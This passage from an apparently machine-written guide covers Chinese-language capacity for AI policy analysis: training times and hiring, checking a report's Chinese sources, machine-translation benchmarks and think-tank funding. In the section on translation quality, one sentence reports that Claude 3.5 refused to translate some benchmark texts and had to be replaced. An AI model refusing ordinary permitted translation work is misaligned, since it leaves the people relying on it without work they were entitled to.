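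Figures for other countries are older or vaguer. In Australia, fewer than 400 pupils without a Chinese-speaking background took Chinese in their last year of school in 2015, according to the Lowy Institute. For Britain, Messingschlager says that the Foreign Office has more diplomats with a Mandarin certificate than it had French speakers a generation ago, but gives neither number. For the rest of Europe, the clearest recent evidence is still the MERICS audit, which counted think-tank experts on China in general. None of these figures shows how many people a European foundation could hire.

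### Testing for technical Chinese

None of these figures measures technical Chinese, and no published count seems to. University enrolments include beginners who give up after a term, and standard exams such as China's HSK assess general Chinese. The US-China Education Trust's working group covered only the social sciences and humanities, so even a full recovery in its numbers might produce few people who can follow a paper on chip design.

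The closest thing to a count of people who can read technical Chinese covers AI researchers. Carnegie China, part of an American think tank, traced people who had published at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. Of the top researchers in its sample, 57% had taken their first degree in China, according to *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* ("Where do the world's young people want to do research?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Plenty of people can therefore read technical Chinese, but most work in laboratories and few write policy reports.

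An employer therefore has to test for the skill. One way is to give candidates two pages of Chinese they haven't seen, such as a procurement notice for a computing centre, and 90 minutes to read them without translation software. The employer can ask for a short English summary, the type and number of chips, and how firmly the buyer has committed itself. It can then ask what candidates would want to find out before publishing anything, and good candidates will list many things. If nobody on the staff can mark the answers, a Chinese-speaking computer science lecturer probably can, for a day's fee.

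### Why so few Americans go to China

The pandemic explains the sudden drop in 2020, when China closed its borders, but not why so few students have come back. Numbers were already falling before the pandemic, from nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, a peak reported in The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026).

One reason is the loss of US government funding. In 2020 President Trump ended the Fulbright programme, the best-known US government scholarship, in mainland China and Hong Kong. Camp reports that the Peace Corps and the Gilman scholarships left China at the same time. According to USCET, the State Department's Critical Language Scholarship and the Boren awards, for students who plan to work in national security, can't pay for study there either. Students could take Chinese government money instead, but many don't want to explain that to a future employer.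 Restoring the scholarships would help, but it might not bring student numbers back to their old level, since they were already falling before the scholarships ended.

Universities have also reduced their ties with China. Some never reopened their programmes there after the pandemic, and others moved them to Taiwan. A few states now have laws so strict that public universities have cancelled study trips and banned orders of books and datasets from China. Many universities wrote their security rules to protect science and engineering, then applied them to every subject. The working group would like more freedom for the humanities and social sciences than for riskier technical fields. That seems sensible for historians, but it would do little for someone who wants to study Chinese AI, which is one of the riskier fields.

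The Chinese government is responsible for much of the rest. It has refused visas to some scholars because of what they study, and it restricts what others can see. Jean Oi, a Stanford political scientist who spoke at the report's launch, said advanced researchers face much tighter restrictions than undergraduates. These are the researchers an AI team would want. The working group heard that incidents involving American students are extremely rare, and that many Chinese academics still want to host them.

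### Security clearances and heritage speakers

Many students also fear that time in China will keep them from getting a government job, and many avoid going to be safe. Governments grant a security clearance only after checking a person's history and foreign ties. Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. Agencies don't seem to publish approval rates for people who have studied there, so there is little evidence that it's harmless either. The wait for a clearance alone can put people off, since a graduate with a consulting offer in June may not wait a year for a job at the State Department.

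Family ties are a separate problem from study, which Levine was discussing, and they weigh most on heritage speakers, people who learned Chinese at home in a family of Chinese or Taiwanese origin. Under the US rules, officials weigh an applicant's relatives, contacts and property abroad against their ties to the United States. An applicant can explain a year spent in Beijing and drop old contacts, but can't remove a family tie to a grandmother in Nanjing. Australian vetting also treats continuing foreign ties as a risk, which, according to the Lowy Institute, makes it hard for Australians of Chinese and Taiwanese origin to get security jobs. Vetting of this kind makes it harder for governments to hire people who already know Chinese.

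The security case for vetting is still strong. USCET wants more Americans to study in China, but it also wants universities to warn them that Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students and recruited a few. Glenn Duffie Shriver, who had studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while applying for jobs at the State Department and the CIA, and pleaded guilty in 2010. Beijing can also put pressure on people by threatening their relatives in China. Messingschlager argues that Western governments should protect experts of Chinese origin because Beijing's repression abroad discourages them from speaking. A vetting officer could worry that Beijing might use the same methods to make an official hand over documents.

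No one knows how many spies vetting stops or how many good analysts it turns away. Neysun Mahboubi, a legal scholar on the working group, took a reasonable middle position at the launch, saying that the risks are real for certain kinds of research but don't justify discouraging students in general.

Open-source analysis needs no security clearance, so most employers in this field have little reason to worry about a candidate's family ties to China. A think tank or newsletter that copies the government's caution about such ties loses some of the best readers of Chinese it could hire and protects no secrets. Even a government office can have uncleared staff read public Chinese documents in an ordinary building and pass their findings to cleared colleagues. It would still need to protect unpublished drafts and its analysts' list of questions, since these would show Beijing what the government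 wants to know.

### How long training takes

The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows 2,200 class hours for an English speaker to reach professional working proficiency in Chinese, or level 3 on its five-level scale. Spanish takes about a third as long. At 25 class hours a week, Chinese takes 88 weeks, so a beginner who started in January 2027 and took no holidays would finish around September 2028. If a day of the trainee's time costs $500, the lower rate used earlier for translation work, the 440 working days would cost $220,000, excluding teaching fees.

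Someone who studies part time, for 4 hours a week and 46 weeks a year, needs about 12 years. A student with 5 hours a week over a 30-week university year gets 600 hours in four years and still needs 1,600 more, or 64 weeks of full-time study. A degree in Chinese is a good start, but an employer shouldn't assume that a new graduate can read a ministry's technical standard without help. A year in China or Taiwan makes a big difference.

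The institute's figure of 2,200 hours is probably too low for anyone else, because its students are paid to learn in small classes and the figure excludes homework. Level 3 also covers only general professional reading, not machine learning. There is no standard figure for learning to read the technical material, but six months of reading papers and procurement notices alongside an engineer seems a reasonable guess for someone already at level 3. Translation software may shorten some of this training, but the team still needs someone who can recognize its errors.

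An 18-month grant is too short to teach a beginner to read Chinese, so it has to pay for people who already have most of the skills.

### Four ways to find the skills

| Remedy | Time until useful | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a Chinese-born AI researcher | Weeks or months | Research papers, company claims | Visas, pay, risk to relatives |
| Pair a linguist with an engineer | Weeks | Notices, standards, translations | Mistakes that neither notices |
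| Send people to Taiwan | 1 to 2 years | General Chinese | Little contact with mainland institutions |
| Pay for fellowships | 1 to 3 years | People who lack one of the three skills | Needs a patient funder |

Chinese-born researchers are the largest group of candidates. In 2025/26, 114,043 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, according to Childs. If 1% of them could read an AI paper critically, they would outnumber everyone enrolled in graduate-level Chinese at American universities in 2021. Not all of them would want the job, because AI companies pay far more than think tanks and a critical report could cause trouble for an author's family in China. An employer should ask new colleagues privately whether they want their names on publications, and accept either answer.

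Keeping such people is also getting harder. Huxiu reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has set a price of $100,000 for the permit that lets foreign graduates stay and work for one to three years, about two-thirds of the cost of a year of skilled work at $700 a day. Huxiu also cites Carnegie's finding that the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27% to 41% in three years, while the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%. Europe has less to draw on, because it keeps only 60% of the researchers it trains, compared with 89% for the United States. Even a brilliant computer scientist from China may know little about how Chinese regulators draft their rules.

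Pairing a linguist with an engineer is the quickest remedy and usually the cheapest. The translation example in the previous section needed the engineer for half a day out of seven, so one part-time engineer could serve several translators. The pair should go through the text together, because the worst mistakes are in sentences that look fine in English. For example, the Chinese word *canshu* can mean the parameters of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, but in a procurement notice it usually means a product's specifications. A linguist who writes "parameters" won't flag it as doubtful, and an engineer who sees the word in a document about AI has no reason to question it. Someone with both skills could catch some of these mistakes by checking ten pages from each project.

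Taiwan is the obvious alternative to the mainland for learning Chinese. Open Doors counted more American students there than on the mainland in 2023/24, and a record number in 2024/25. But Taiwan's gain of 579 students since 2018/19 offset only about 6% of the mainland's loss, and Open Doors recorded a fall in Hong Kong too. Taiwan also uses different technical terms. Artificial intelligence is *rengong zhineng* on the mainland and *rengong zhihui* in Taiwan, and the words for chip, software and algorithm differ as well, so an analyst who searches mainland websites for the Taiwanese terms will miss most of the relevant material. An analyst can learn the mainland terms in a few weeks. Learning how a Chinese ministry works takes much longer, and the working group insists that study elsewhere can't replace time on the mainland.

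Fellowships can teach people whichever skill they lack. The working group wants the US government to create one for serious American scholars in China, modelled partly on the arrangements of the 1970s. The Chinese government offers subsidised visits for school and college students, but these last one to three weeks, which is too short to train anyone. A foundation that wants more people who can read technical Chinese might do better to support those who already have some of the skills, by sending a translator to a computer science department for a year, or a Chinese-speaking engineer to a centre that studies Chinese law. Messingschlager recommends that governments do something similar, with intensive Chinese courses in mid-career and periods of work in Beijing or Shanghai.

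For a report due within a year, the best choice is to hire someone who already reads technical Chinese or, failing that, to form a pair. Study in Taiwan and fellowships make sense for an organisation that expects to still be doing this work in 2030. A team of four might have one Chinese-born or heritage-speaking engineer, one translator, one specialist in Chinese regulation and one editor who regularly asks the other three for the evidence behind their claims. None of this will protect the team from pressure to sound tough on China, which affects fluent speakers as much as anyone.

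### Check a finished report's notes

A reader who knows no Chinese can get a rough idea of whether a team read Chinese sources by sorting the report's notes about China into three groups: Chinese originals, translations of Chinese texts, and English secondary sources such as news stories and other think tanks' reports. At half a minute each, 200 notes take less than two hours. A reader with less time can sort only the notes behind the main conclusions.

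The Lowy Institute article has only nine links, so they take a few minutes to check. Four support statements about Australian schools, public spending and intelligence work, and a fifth is to Mokry's study, an English secondary source. So at most four can be Chinese originals or translations. Two of these concern the output of the state news agency Xinhua and the Chinese foreign ministry's press briefings. The other two concern China's use of the phrase "both sides should meet each other halfway" during its diplomatic freeze with Australia in 2020–22.

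Four out of nine is respectable for an article mainly about Australia. The author's most interesting claim about Chinese is that the phrase sounds balanced but in practice blames the other side. The article gives the phrase only in English. The Chinese is *xiangxiang er xing*, roughly "walk towards each other", and a reader needs it to search for other uses and see whether Beijing also says it to countries it isn't quarrelling with.

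Tony Peng's *Recode China AI* digest from October 2026 does better on language. Of its 132 stories, 68 (52%) were in Chinese, and the other 64 count as secondary sources. News stories in Chinese can be secondary sources too, so the share of primary sources is probably well below 52%. Someone would have to open the 68 stories to find the exact share. Peng's sources disagreed about DeepSeek's fundraising, for example, and one company filing would be more useful there than ten more Chinese articles.

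A Chinese source can be further from the evidence than an English one. The Huxiu article is in Chinese, but its figures on AI researchers come from a study by Carnegie, an American think tank. Citing Huxiu for those figures would make a report look better sourced than citing Carnegie directly.

A count of Chinese-language references can't prove that anyone on the team read the sources in Chinese, because an author can copy a reference from someone else's notes or paste a page into translation software. It also can't show which documents the author missed, or whether the ones cited are true. A low count is sometimes fine in a report on how well a Chinese model writes code, which may need test results and hardly any Chinese texts, but it's a bad sign in a report on what Beijing intends. Even when the references look good, someone who reads Chinese should check the few that the main conclusion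 depends on. If one of them doesn't support the sentence it is attached to, that person should check ten more before the report is used.

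## Decide what machine translation can replace

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do much of the routine work of a team that reads Chinese. They can translate a ministry notice in seconds, extract the buyer, price and date from thousands of contracts, and sort a day's news by subject. They can search by meaning, so an English question about chip smuggling can turn up a Chinese article that never uses the Chinese word for "smuggling". An editor still has to decide which results a fluent reader must check before they go into a report.

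### How good the translations are

The best models probably translate Chinese policy and technical documents into English about as well as a competent professional, though the evidence has gaps. The clearest comparison with human translators, now a year old, is *DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 systems on 200 long specialist texts. It kept only texts on which two leading models had each failed at least eight of the experts' checkpoints. Across translation into English and into Chinese, GPT-5 scored 76.7 out of 100 and a human expert scored 80.2. GPT-5 scored 84.5 into English, the direction most analysts need, and 68.8 into Chinese. The human score isn't split by direction, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 beat the expert at translating into English.

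Some models in that test, especially those that reason at length before answering, summarised the text instead of translating it. This problem seems to have shrunk. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 46 to 74 when the researchers gave it more detailed instructions, although they also changed the model that scored the translations.

For technical text, the largest test comes from the Chinese company Tencent. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, ran 22 systems on 10,000 difficult passages in both directions, and another model scored the results. GPT-5.5 scored 91.4 into English, compared with 77.8 for Microsoft Translator. The researchers also counted how often a translation contained the exact technical terms they expected. These are the averages for all 22 systems in both directions:

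| Subject | Quality score (0–100) | Expected terms matched |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 91.9 | 59% |
| News | 89.3 | 56% |
| Military | 88.0 | 54% |
| Science and technology | 87.7 | 66% |
| History | 75.7 | 45% |

The best system matched only 64.5% of the terms. This figure understates accuracy because acceptable synonyms counted as misses. The Chinese word *suanli*, for example, can be translated as "computing power" or "compute". But inconsistent terms make the translations harder to search or count.

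A glossary helps, but less reliably than one might expect. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on annual reports from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Given a list of the correct terms, the systems got 58% to 88% of them right in English, compared with 50% to 70% when the list contained random words from the reports. One system improved from 65% to 88%, but another only from 70% to 72%. One team had to replace Claude 3.5 because it refused to translate some of the texts.

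The newest scores are from November 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) tested models on 5,000 samples from real use, including 500 on politics and 500 on technology. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.5 on politics and 92.2 on technology, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 91.7 and 92.7. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored highest, at 94.3 and 94.9, but it was also one of the two judges. The team doesn't give separate scores for Chinese into English.

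A model with a high average score can still make serious mistakes. Tencent's own translation model averaged 91.3, yet the judges found at least one mistranslation in 32% of its samples and an omission or addition in 5.5%. About 2% scored below 60. The 10,000-character policy from the section on translation projects is about as long as 54 HardMTBench passages. If each passage independently had a 2% chance of being badly translated, about two in three policies of that length would contain at least one bad passage.

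Small differences between models' scores mean little. When ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English for the Hunyuan team, the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points. HardMTBench may also no longer distinguish the best models. On a scoring method that both Tencent papers used, GPT-6.1 Sol got 92.0 in November, the same as GPT-5.5 in May.

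There is less evidence on political tone. Gao and Wang's *A tale of two 'contexts'* compared ChatGPT-4o with human interpreters on Chinese speeches at the UN General Assembly and reported ideological differences. It examined pronouns, metaphors and modal verbs such as "must" and "should". The model is now old, but a wrong modal verb would barely change an average score, even if it overstated a government's commitment.

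### What happens when a model reads first

The state news agency Xinhua publishes about 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages, according to the Lowy Institute article on Australia's shortage of Mandarin speakers. Skimming one day's output at three minutes an article would take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour days. The real load may be smaller because some articles are probably translations of others. The count could also include photographs and videos, since NAMPA's *Xinhua*, a page from Namibia's news agency, gives the same figure for "media publications" rather than articles.

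If a model filters the 15,000 articles and a person reads 1% of them, that person has 150 articles to read, which takes 7.5 hours. Which articles the person sees depends on two error rates, and nobody seems to have published either for Chinese policy sources. The rates below are therefore assumptions. The example also assumes that 100 of the 15,000 articles matter and that, if the model flags more than 150, the reader picks 150 of them at random.

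| Important articles the model catches | Other articles it flags by mistake | Total flagged | Important articles the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 155 | 78 |
| 80% | 5% | 825 | 15 |
| 95% | 5% | 840 | 17 |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a filter would wrongly flag 745 of 14,900 unimportant articles, enough to make the useful ones hard to find. Catching more of the important articles barely helps unless the false alarms fall too. Asking the model to rank the articles would probably work better than a yes-or-no filter, because the reader could start at the top.

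In the first row of the table, the model also rejects 20 important articles, about one in every 740 it rejects. Reading 150 random rejects a day would double the reading time and find one important article about every five days.

Testing the model on documents that specialists already consider important takes less work. If it catches 40 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. This test somewhat overstates the model's performance, because people had already found those documents. The model may still miss a provincial notice on electricity prices that never mentions AI but determines whether a data centre is affordable to run.

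Some sources are small enough to read without filtering them first. China's foreign ministry held 230 press briefings in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute article. At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 14 working days a year.

### Does cheap translation end the language shortage?

The CIA closed its public translation service in 2013, partly because people could find machine translation online. The case for replacing human translation with machine translation is much stronger now. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) cites research that rated GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek about level with junior human translators. Most Chinese documents would realistically go untranslated otherwise, so a draft with a few mistakes is a big improvement.

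Others argue that easy access to machine translation makes fluent readers more valuable. The Lowy Institute article accepts that Australia needs AI to sort so much material, but says this makes it more harmful to have too few Mandarin speakers to check the results. Analysts who all use the same tools will see the same summaries and miss the same things. Messingschlager argues that software loses nuance, because the same Chinese phrase can signal obedience, irony or dissent depending on the context. Neither author tests a model. A current model might well explain the slogan about meeting "halfway" correctly if asked, but an analyst would first have to suspect that the phrase needed explaining.

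The translation tests support the first side on ordinary text. They also weaken the idea that anyone who knows both languages can check a translation well. The Hunyuan team's automatic judge picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average human annotator, even though the team had based the correct answers partly on the annotators' own scores. A translator of general texts may be no better than a second model at spotting a wrong chip term. Someone who knows both the language and the subject is probably better, but these tests didn't measure that.

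The tests also can't show whether a model would notice an unauthoritative source or a missing document, because the model only has to translate the text it is given. Past mistakes support the second side. Eric Schmidt misreported the 2017 AI plan even though good translations were already free. The House committee's report treated researchers' words as evidence of Beijing's motives, a mistake about authorship that a better translation wouldn't have corrected. Models can also look up an author or search for a later version, but someone has to know that these checks matter.

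Machine translation also removes only part of the cost. If the three days of translating in the earlier example were free, the price would fall from $4,900 to $2,800. Models could shorten other steps too, but a publisher would still have to pay for the checking.

Cheap machine translation has largely ended the shortage of Chinese-language capacity for people who want to know roughly what a document says, but not for people who publish conclusions that depend on the meaning of a term, a source's authority or having found the latest version. An organisation can now employ fewer people to produce draft translations, but it should keep the specialists who check them.

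There is weak evidence that people and models translate well together. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a model to rank entries in a translation contest. Machine drafts that people corrected ranked first or second in every language pair that included them, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked about 13th on average. The model may rank translations higher when they stay close to the original's structure, so this doesn't prove that the corrected drafts were better.

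### What to automate and what to check

The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An analyst can tolerate a mistranslated sentence in background reading, but a sentence that a minister will quote has to be translated correctly.

| Task | Give to the model | Give to a fluent reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the news | Rank articles from large sources | A test on 50 known documents, then a few random rejects each week |
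| Read for background | Translate and summarise | Nothing, until someone wants to cite the document |
| Extract names, sums and dates | Fill in the dataset | 100 random records and the 20 largest sums |
| Search | Suggest documents and Chinese search terms | Whether the search missed a later version or an obvious source |
| Translate for publication | Write the first draft | Every line against the Chinese |
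| Support a main conclusion | Find the passage | The passage, its context, and who issued it and when |

Checking the 100 random records produces an error rate to publish. If four are wrong, the rate for the whole dataset is probably between 2% and 10%. The largest sums need their own check because one misplaced zero can distort a total. If 1,000 contracts are worth 2 billion yuan in total and the model reads a 100 million yuan contract as 1 billion, the total rises by 45%, even though the other 999 records are correct.

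Names need checking too. An earlier Tencent model translated a woman's name, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains". An extraction tool that made this mistake would leave her out of the dataset, and someone reading only the translation would have no reason to look for her.

Before translating anything, the team should agree on a glossary. *Building from Scratch* (2025) describes a sensible way to do this for legal terms, in which a model proposes matches and legal experts correct and approve them. The team should then tell the model to translate in full without summarising, and use a simple program to compare the number of paragraphs in the original and the translation and list any refusals. No one needs to read Chinese to run these checks, and they catch some of the worst omissions.

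A second model can check the translation for mistakes before the fluent reader starts. It should come from a different developer, since a model checking its own work may repeat its misreading. Two models can still make the same error, so a main conclusion needs the human check even when they agree.

The published report should name the model and version, the date, the tasks the model did, and what people checked. A note of four sentences is usually enough: "A language model selected 150 of 15,000 articles, and an analyst read those 150 in Chinese. In an earlier test the model found 40 of 50 important documents. It also drafted the translations. A fluent reader checked all 12 quoted passages against the originals and corrected three." The report should also link to the Chinese texts and say which translations nobody checked.

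Whoever commissions the report should ask for these figures in the contract, because they are easy to record during the work but very hard to reconstruct later, especially if the developer has withdrawn the model.

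## Trace who paid for the work

Fluent Chinese readers and careful checks cost money, and most of the people who pay for them care how policy towards China turns out. A reader who knows who funded a report can often tell why it covers censorship instead of factory robots, and which of its findings nobody had much reason to question.

### Where to look

The first place to look is the report's funding note, which is usually near the acknowledgements. For example, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, an ASPI study of Chinese censorship and surveillance, credit the Human Rights Foundation with funding the report, but don't say how much it gave or who proposed the subject. If a report has no funding note, the organisation may have paid from its core funding, and the next place to look is its annual report.

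An annual report shows how much an organisation depends on each kind of funder. ASPI's *2023–24 Annual Report* (2025) gives revenue of about 12.2 million Australian dollars. Governments supplied about 80% of this: 33% was core funding from the Australian Defence Department, 29% came from other federal agencies, 14% from foreign governments, and about 4% from Australian states and territories. Defence companies supplied 3.6%. Government funding is therefore a better place to start than defence-company funding when assessing ASPI's independence.

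Annual reports come out late, though. ASPI's accounting year ends in June and *The party's AI* came out in December 2025, so the Human Rights Foundation's payment may be missing from ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2026) and not appear until 2027.

Funders' grant pages usually give the date, amount, length and purpose of each grant. It helps to search them by the legal recipient's name, because foundations often list grants to CSET under Georgetown University.

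Tax filings appear later but are harder to leave things out of. American private foundations must list every grant in a yearly return that anyone can read online, although the return can appear more than ten months after the year it covers. Charities can keep their donors' names out of the public copy of their own returns, so it's better to search the giver's return. The giver may not be the organization that recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mostly recommends how to spend the money of Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2025), called Good Ventures its main funder in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. There may be much less to find outside the United States. Reporters who tried to trace the money behind Australian think tanks called the picture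 "murky" in Capital Brief's *Think tank funding fight*.

### CSET's grants

CSET is a good organisation to practise on, because it publishes a lot about its donors and is still easy to misread.

Secondary accounts disagree about how much money it started with, but the grant page shows that Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown $55 million over five years in January 2019. Good Ventures lists the same sum for the grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended. This table adds the foundation's later grants and two from the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* pages.

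| Funder | Awarded | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | Launch CSET |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $8 million | Not given | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2021 | $38.92 million | 3 years | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | After August 2021 | $3.33 million | 3 years | A project on risky biological research |
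| Hewlett Foundation | March 2022 | $3 million | 3 years | The CyberAI programme |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2024 | $275,000 | 1 year | CSET's work on AI and security |

The four grants from Open Philanthropy total $105.25 million. About 97% of that money, all but the biology grant, was core funding or close to it. Hewlett's CyberAI grant falls between core and project funding, since it supported one programme but let CSET choose many of the questions within it.

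CSET announced in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had increased its funding by $42 million. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, described this as one grant in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, but no grant page shows that sum. It probably combines the $38.92 million and $3.33 million grants, which total $42.25 million. If so, counting all three figures would overstate the foundation's funding by about $42 million.

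A grant can also pay for work done years after it was made. Hewlett made its two grants to CSET in 2022 and 2024, but their terms ran into March and October 2025. If CSET spent them evenly, they paid for about $420,000 of work in 2025. CSET also expected its money from Open Philanthropy to cover the whole period from 2019 to 2025, even though the term of a three-year grant made in August 2021 would suggest an end date of August 2024.

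### Why Open Philanthropy is missing from the 2025 list

CSET's annual report for 2025 lists Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as donors of $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt and the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, Forterra and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $100,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. The donor list doesn't include Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures.

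CSET's *2023 Annual Report* put Open Philanthropy at $100 million or more, and CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) put it at $10 million or more. The apparent drop came from a change in the bands and doesn't show the foundation leaving in stages, since both lists seem to add up gifts over several years. The 2025 list, by contrast, covers only gifts made that year. CSET's *Funding Policy*, which has a longer-term list, still has Open Philanthropy at the top.

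The absence therefore shows only that CSET listed no new gift from the foundation in 2025. The 2021 grants were meant to last through that year, so CSET may well have still been spending the foundation's money, and the two had not necessarily fallen out.

The size of the 2025 gifts makes this more likely. If every donor gave the minimum for its band, the gifts would total about $2.4 million. CSET's 49 resident staff would cost about $7.5 million a year at the $154,000 each used earlier for skilled work. Falls and Google.org may have given several times the minimum, but if they didn't, earlier gifts must have paid for much of the work. The donor lists can't show whether Coefficient Giving has supported CSET since then, but the foundation was still funding similar work elsewhere. Open Philanthropy recorded a $2.5 million gift in 2025 to RAND, where CSET's founding director had become president.

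Comparing the two kinds of list can narrow down a donor's total. Nvidia is in the $2,500 to $14,999 band on the longer-term list as well, so all its listed gifts would pay for at most about five weeks of one analyst's time. Open Philanthropy gave at least 7,000 times as much, although critics will notice Nvidia's name on the list.

Small gifts can still get donors some access to analysts. CSET invites companies and other supporters to join its Forum, a membership programme that offers closer contact with its experts. A company that wants to explain its view of the chip rules to an analyst may find this contact more useful than paying for a report.

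### What different funders want to know

Funders differ most clearly in the research questions they fund. The last column of this table is mainly inferred from the funders' interests, since foundations seldom publish the proposals they reject.

| Funder | Tends to support | Has less reason to support |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk foundations | AGI, dangerous uses of AI, chips, talks between rivals | How Chinese hospitals use AI |
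| Technology companies | Competition with China, effects of regulation | Their own dependence on China |
| Defence contractors | Chinese military AI, gaps in Western forces | Whether a threat is smaller than it looks |
| Western governments | Who leads in research, reliance on China, interference | Failures of their own policies |
| Taiwan's government | Chinese military pressure, chip supply, disinformation | The cost to other countries of defending Taiwan |
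| Human rights groups | Surveillance, censorship, Western complicity | Benefits of AI to Chinese users |
| Chinese organisations | Trade, exchanges, cooperation | Surveillance and military use |

Open Philanthropy explained the founding grant to CSET at unusual length. It thought that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can encourage an arms race. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring about harmful regulation too early. The foundation has also paid for talks with rivals. *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a grant of $101,187 for experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to discuss ways of preventing conflict over military AI. The work on China that the foundation funds is neither all hawkish nor all conciliatory.

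The description "funded by the technology industry" is nearly meaningless unless you know which company paid, because companies want different policies. Transformer reported that Nvidia calls chip export controls "misguided", while the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wants tighter ones. Companies that rent out computing power may also want different rules from those that sell chips. In the year to September 2024, the think tank CNAS received at least $500,000 each from Amazon, Microsoft, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, Open Philanthropy and a Pentagon agency. No single conclusion about China would please all five. Several donors with different interests may protect a think tank's independence better than one donor with a policy of non-interference, unless they all want the same thing. These five might well agree that AI deserves more government attention.

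Governments can fund research questions that later shape public debate. According to ASPI's *Funding & Team*, the US State Department, the Australian government and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, paid for the first version of ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker. The tracker ranks countries by highly cited research, which frames research as a race between them even if every citation count is correct. Since 2025 ASPI has sold subscriptions to its data products. This makes it less dependent on those funders, but gives it an interest in keeping customers worried so that they renew.

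Taiwan's government usually appears on American donor lists as the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, its unofficial embassy, so a search for "Taiwan" can miss it. Brookings and CSIS are among the Washington think tanks that have listed it. doc.surf's *Australian Strategic Policy Institute* names Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands as funders of ASPI around 2020. The page copies a Wikipedia article, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to search ASPI's annual reports for those years.

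Chinese money has become hard for Western institutions to accept openly. The best-known source is the China-United States Exchange Foundation, which Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first leader after the handover, helped to found. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin refused its money for a new China centre after Senator Ted Cruz objected. No Chinese company or government body seems to appear by name on CSET's longer-term donor list, but it includes anonymous donors. Authors may also have Chinese consulting clients, who wouldn't appear on a think tank's donor list. A reader can check the authors' biographies for such work.

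### Two reports that the Human Rights Foundation sponsored

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York group that campaigns against dictatorships, runs a programme to expose how authoritarian governments use AI and to give dissidents AI tools of their own. *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* describes one of the programme's first grants, which paid a pro-democracy group to examine how China's government uses AI to "bolster its digital dictatorship" and exports the tools. That description states the main finding before the research has been done. But a funder with a stake in the findings can also pay for valuable evidence that nobody else would collect. *HRF's AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026) announces support for monthly briefings on Chinese surveillance and for a database of protests in China, which had recorded more than 14,000 cases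 of dissent since June 2022, many of which censors would otherwise have erased.

*The party's AI* is a similar case. ASPI's researchers tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and read more than 100 job advertisements for censors. They concluded that AI now does much of the work of online censorship but still needs people for political judgement. The funder probably influenced the choice of subject more than the results, which another team could check by repeating the tests. But because the researchers chose images likely to trigger censorship, the tests can't show how often a model would refuse an ordinary user's photograph. Ryan and colleagues also warned that the areas they studied don't represent the full range of AI in China, a caveat that is easily lost when someone quotes the report as an account of "Chinese AI".

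The other report, "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", needs more caution. Strategy Risks, a company that sells research on the risks of dealing with China, wrote it with money from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF). HRF was a partner as well as a sponsor, since it called the study a "joint report" in a separate statement. According to HRF's summary of the findings, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), two Chinese laboratories with links to state surveillance had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. One laboratory's papers contained 17 acknowledgements of money from three American agencies.

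Readers can check the papers and acknowledgements, but how much harm the papers did is much less certain. HRF writes in a heading that American money reaches "Chinese surveillance partners", but it also quotes a passage from the report explaining that Chinese laboratories rarely receive the money directly and benefit through co-authorship and shared knowledge. HRF also cites AlphaTracker as able to monitor individuals in crowded settings. It appears to be a tool that scientists built to track laboratory mice, not crowds of people, though someone might adapt it for that.

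Both the sponsor, HRF, which campaigns against such surveillance, and Strategy Risks, which sells advice on avoiding Chinese partners, had reasons to emphasise the danger. That isn't evidence of dishonesty, but it is a good reason to read a few of the 3,000 papers before repeating the claim.

### How money can affect the findings

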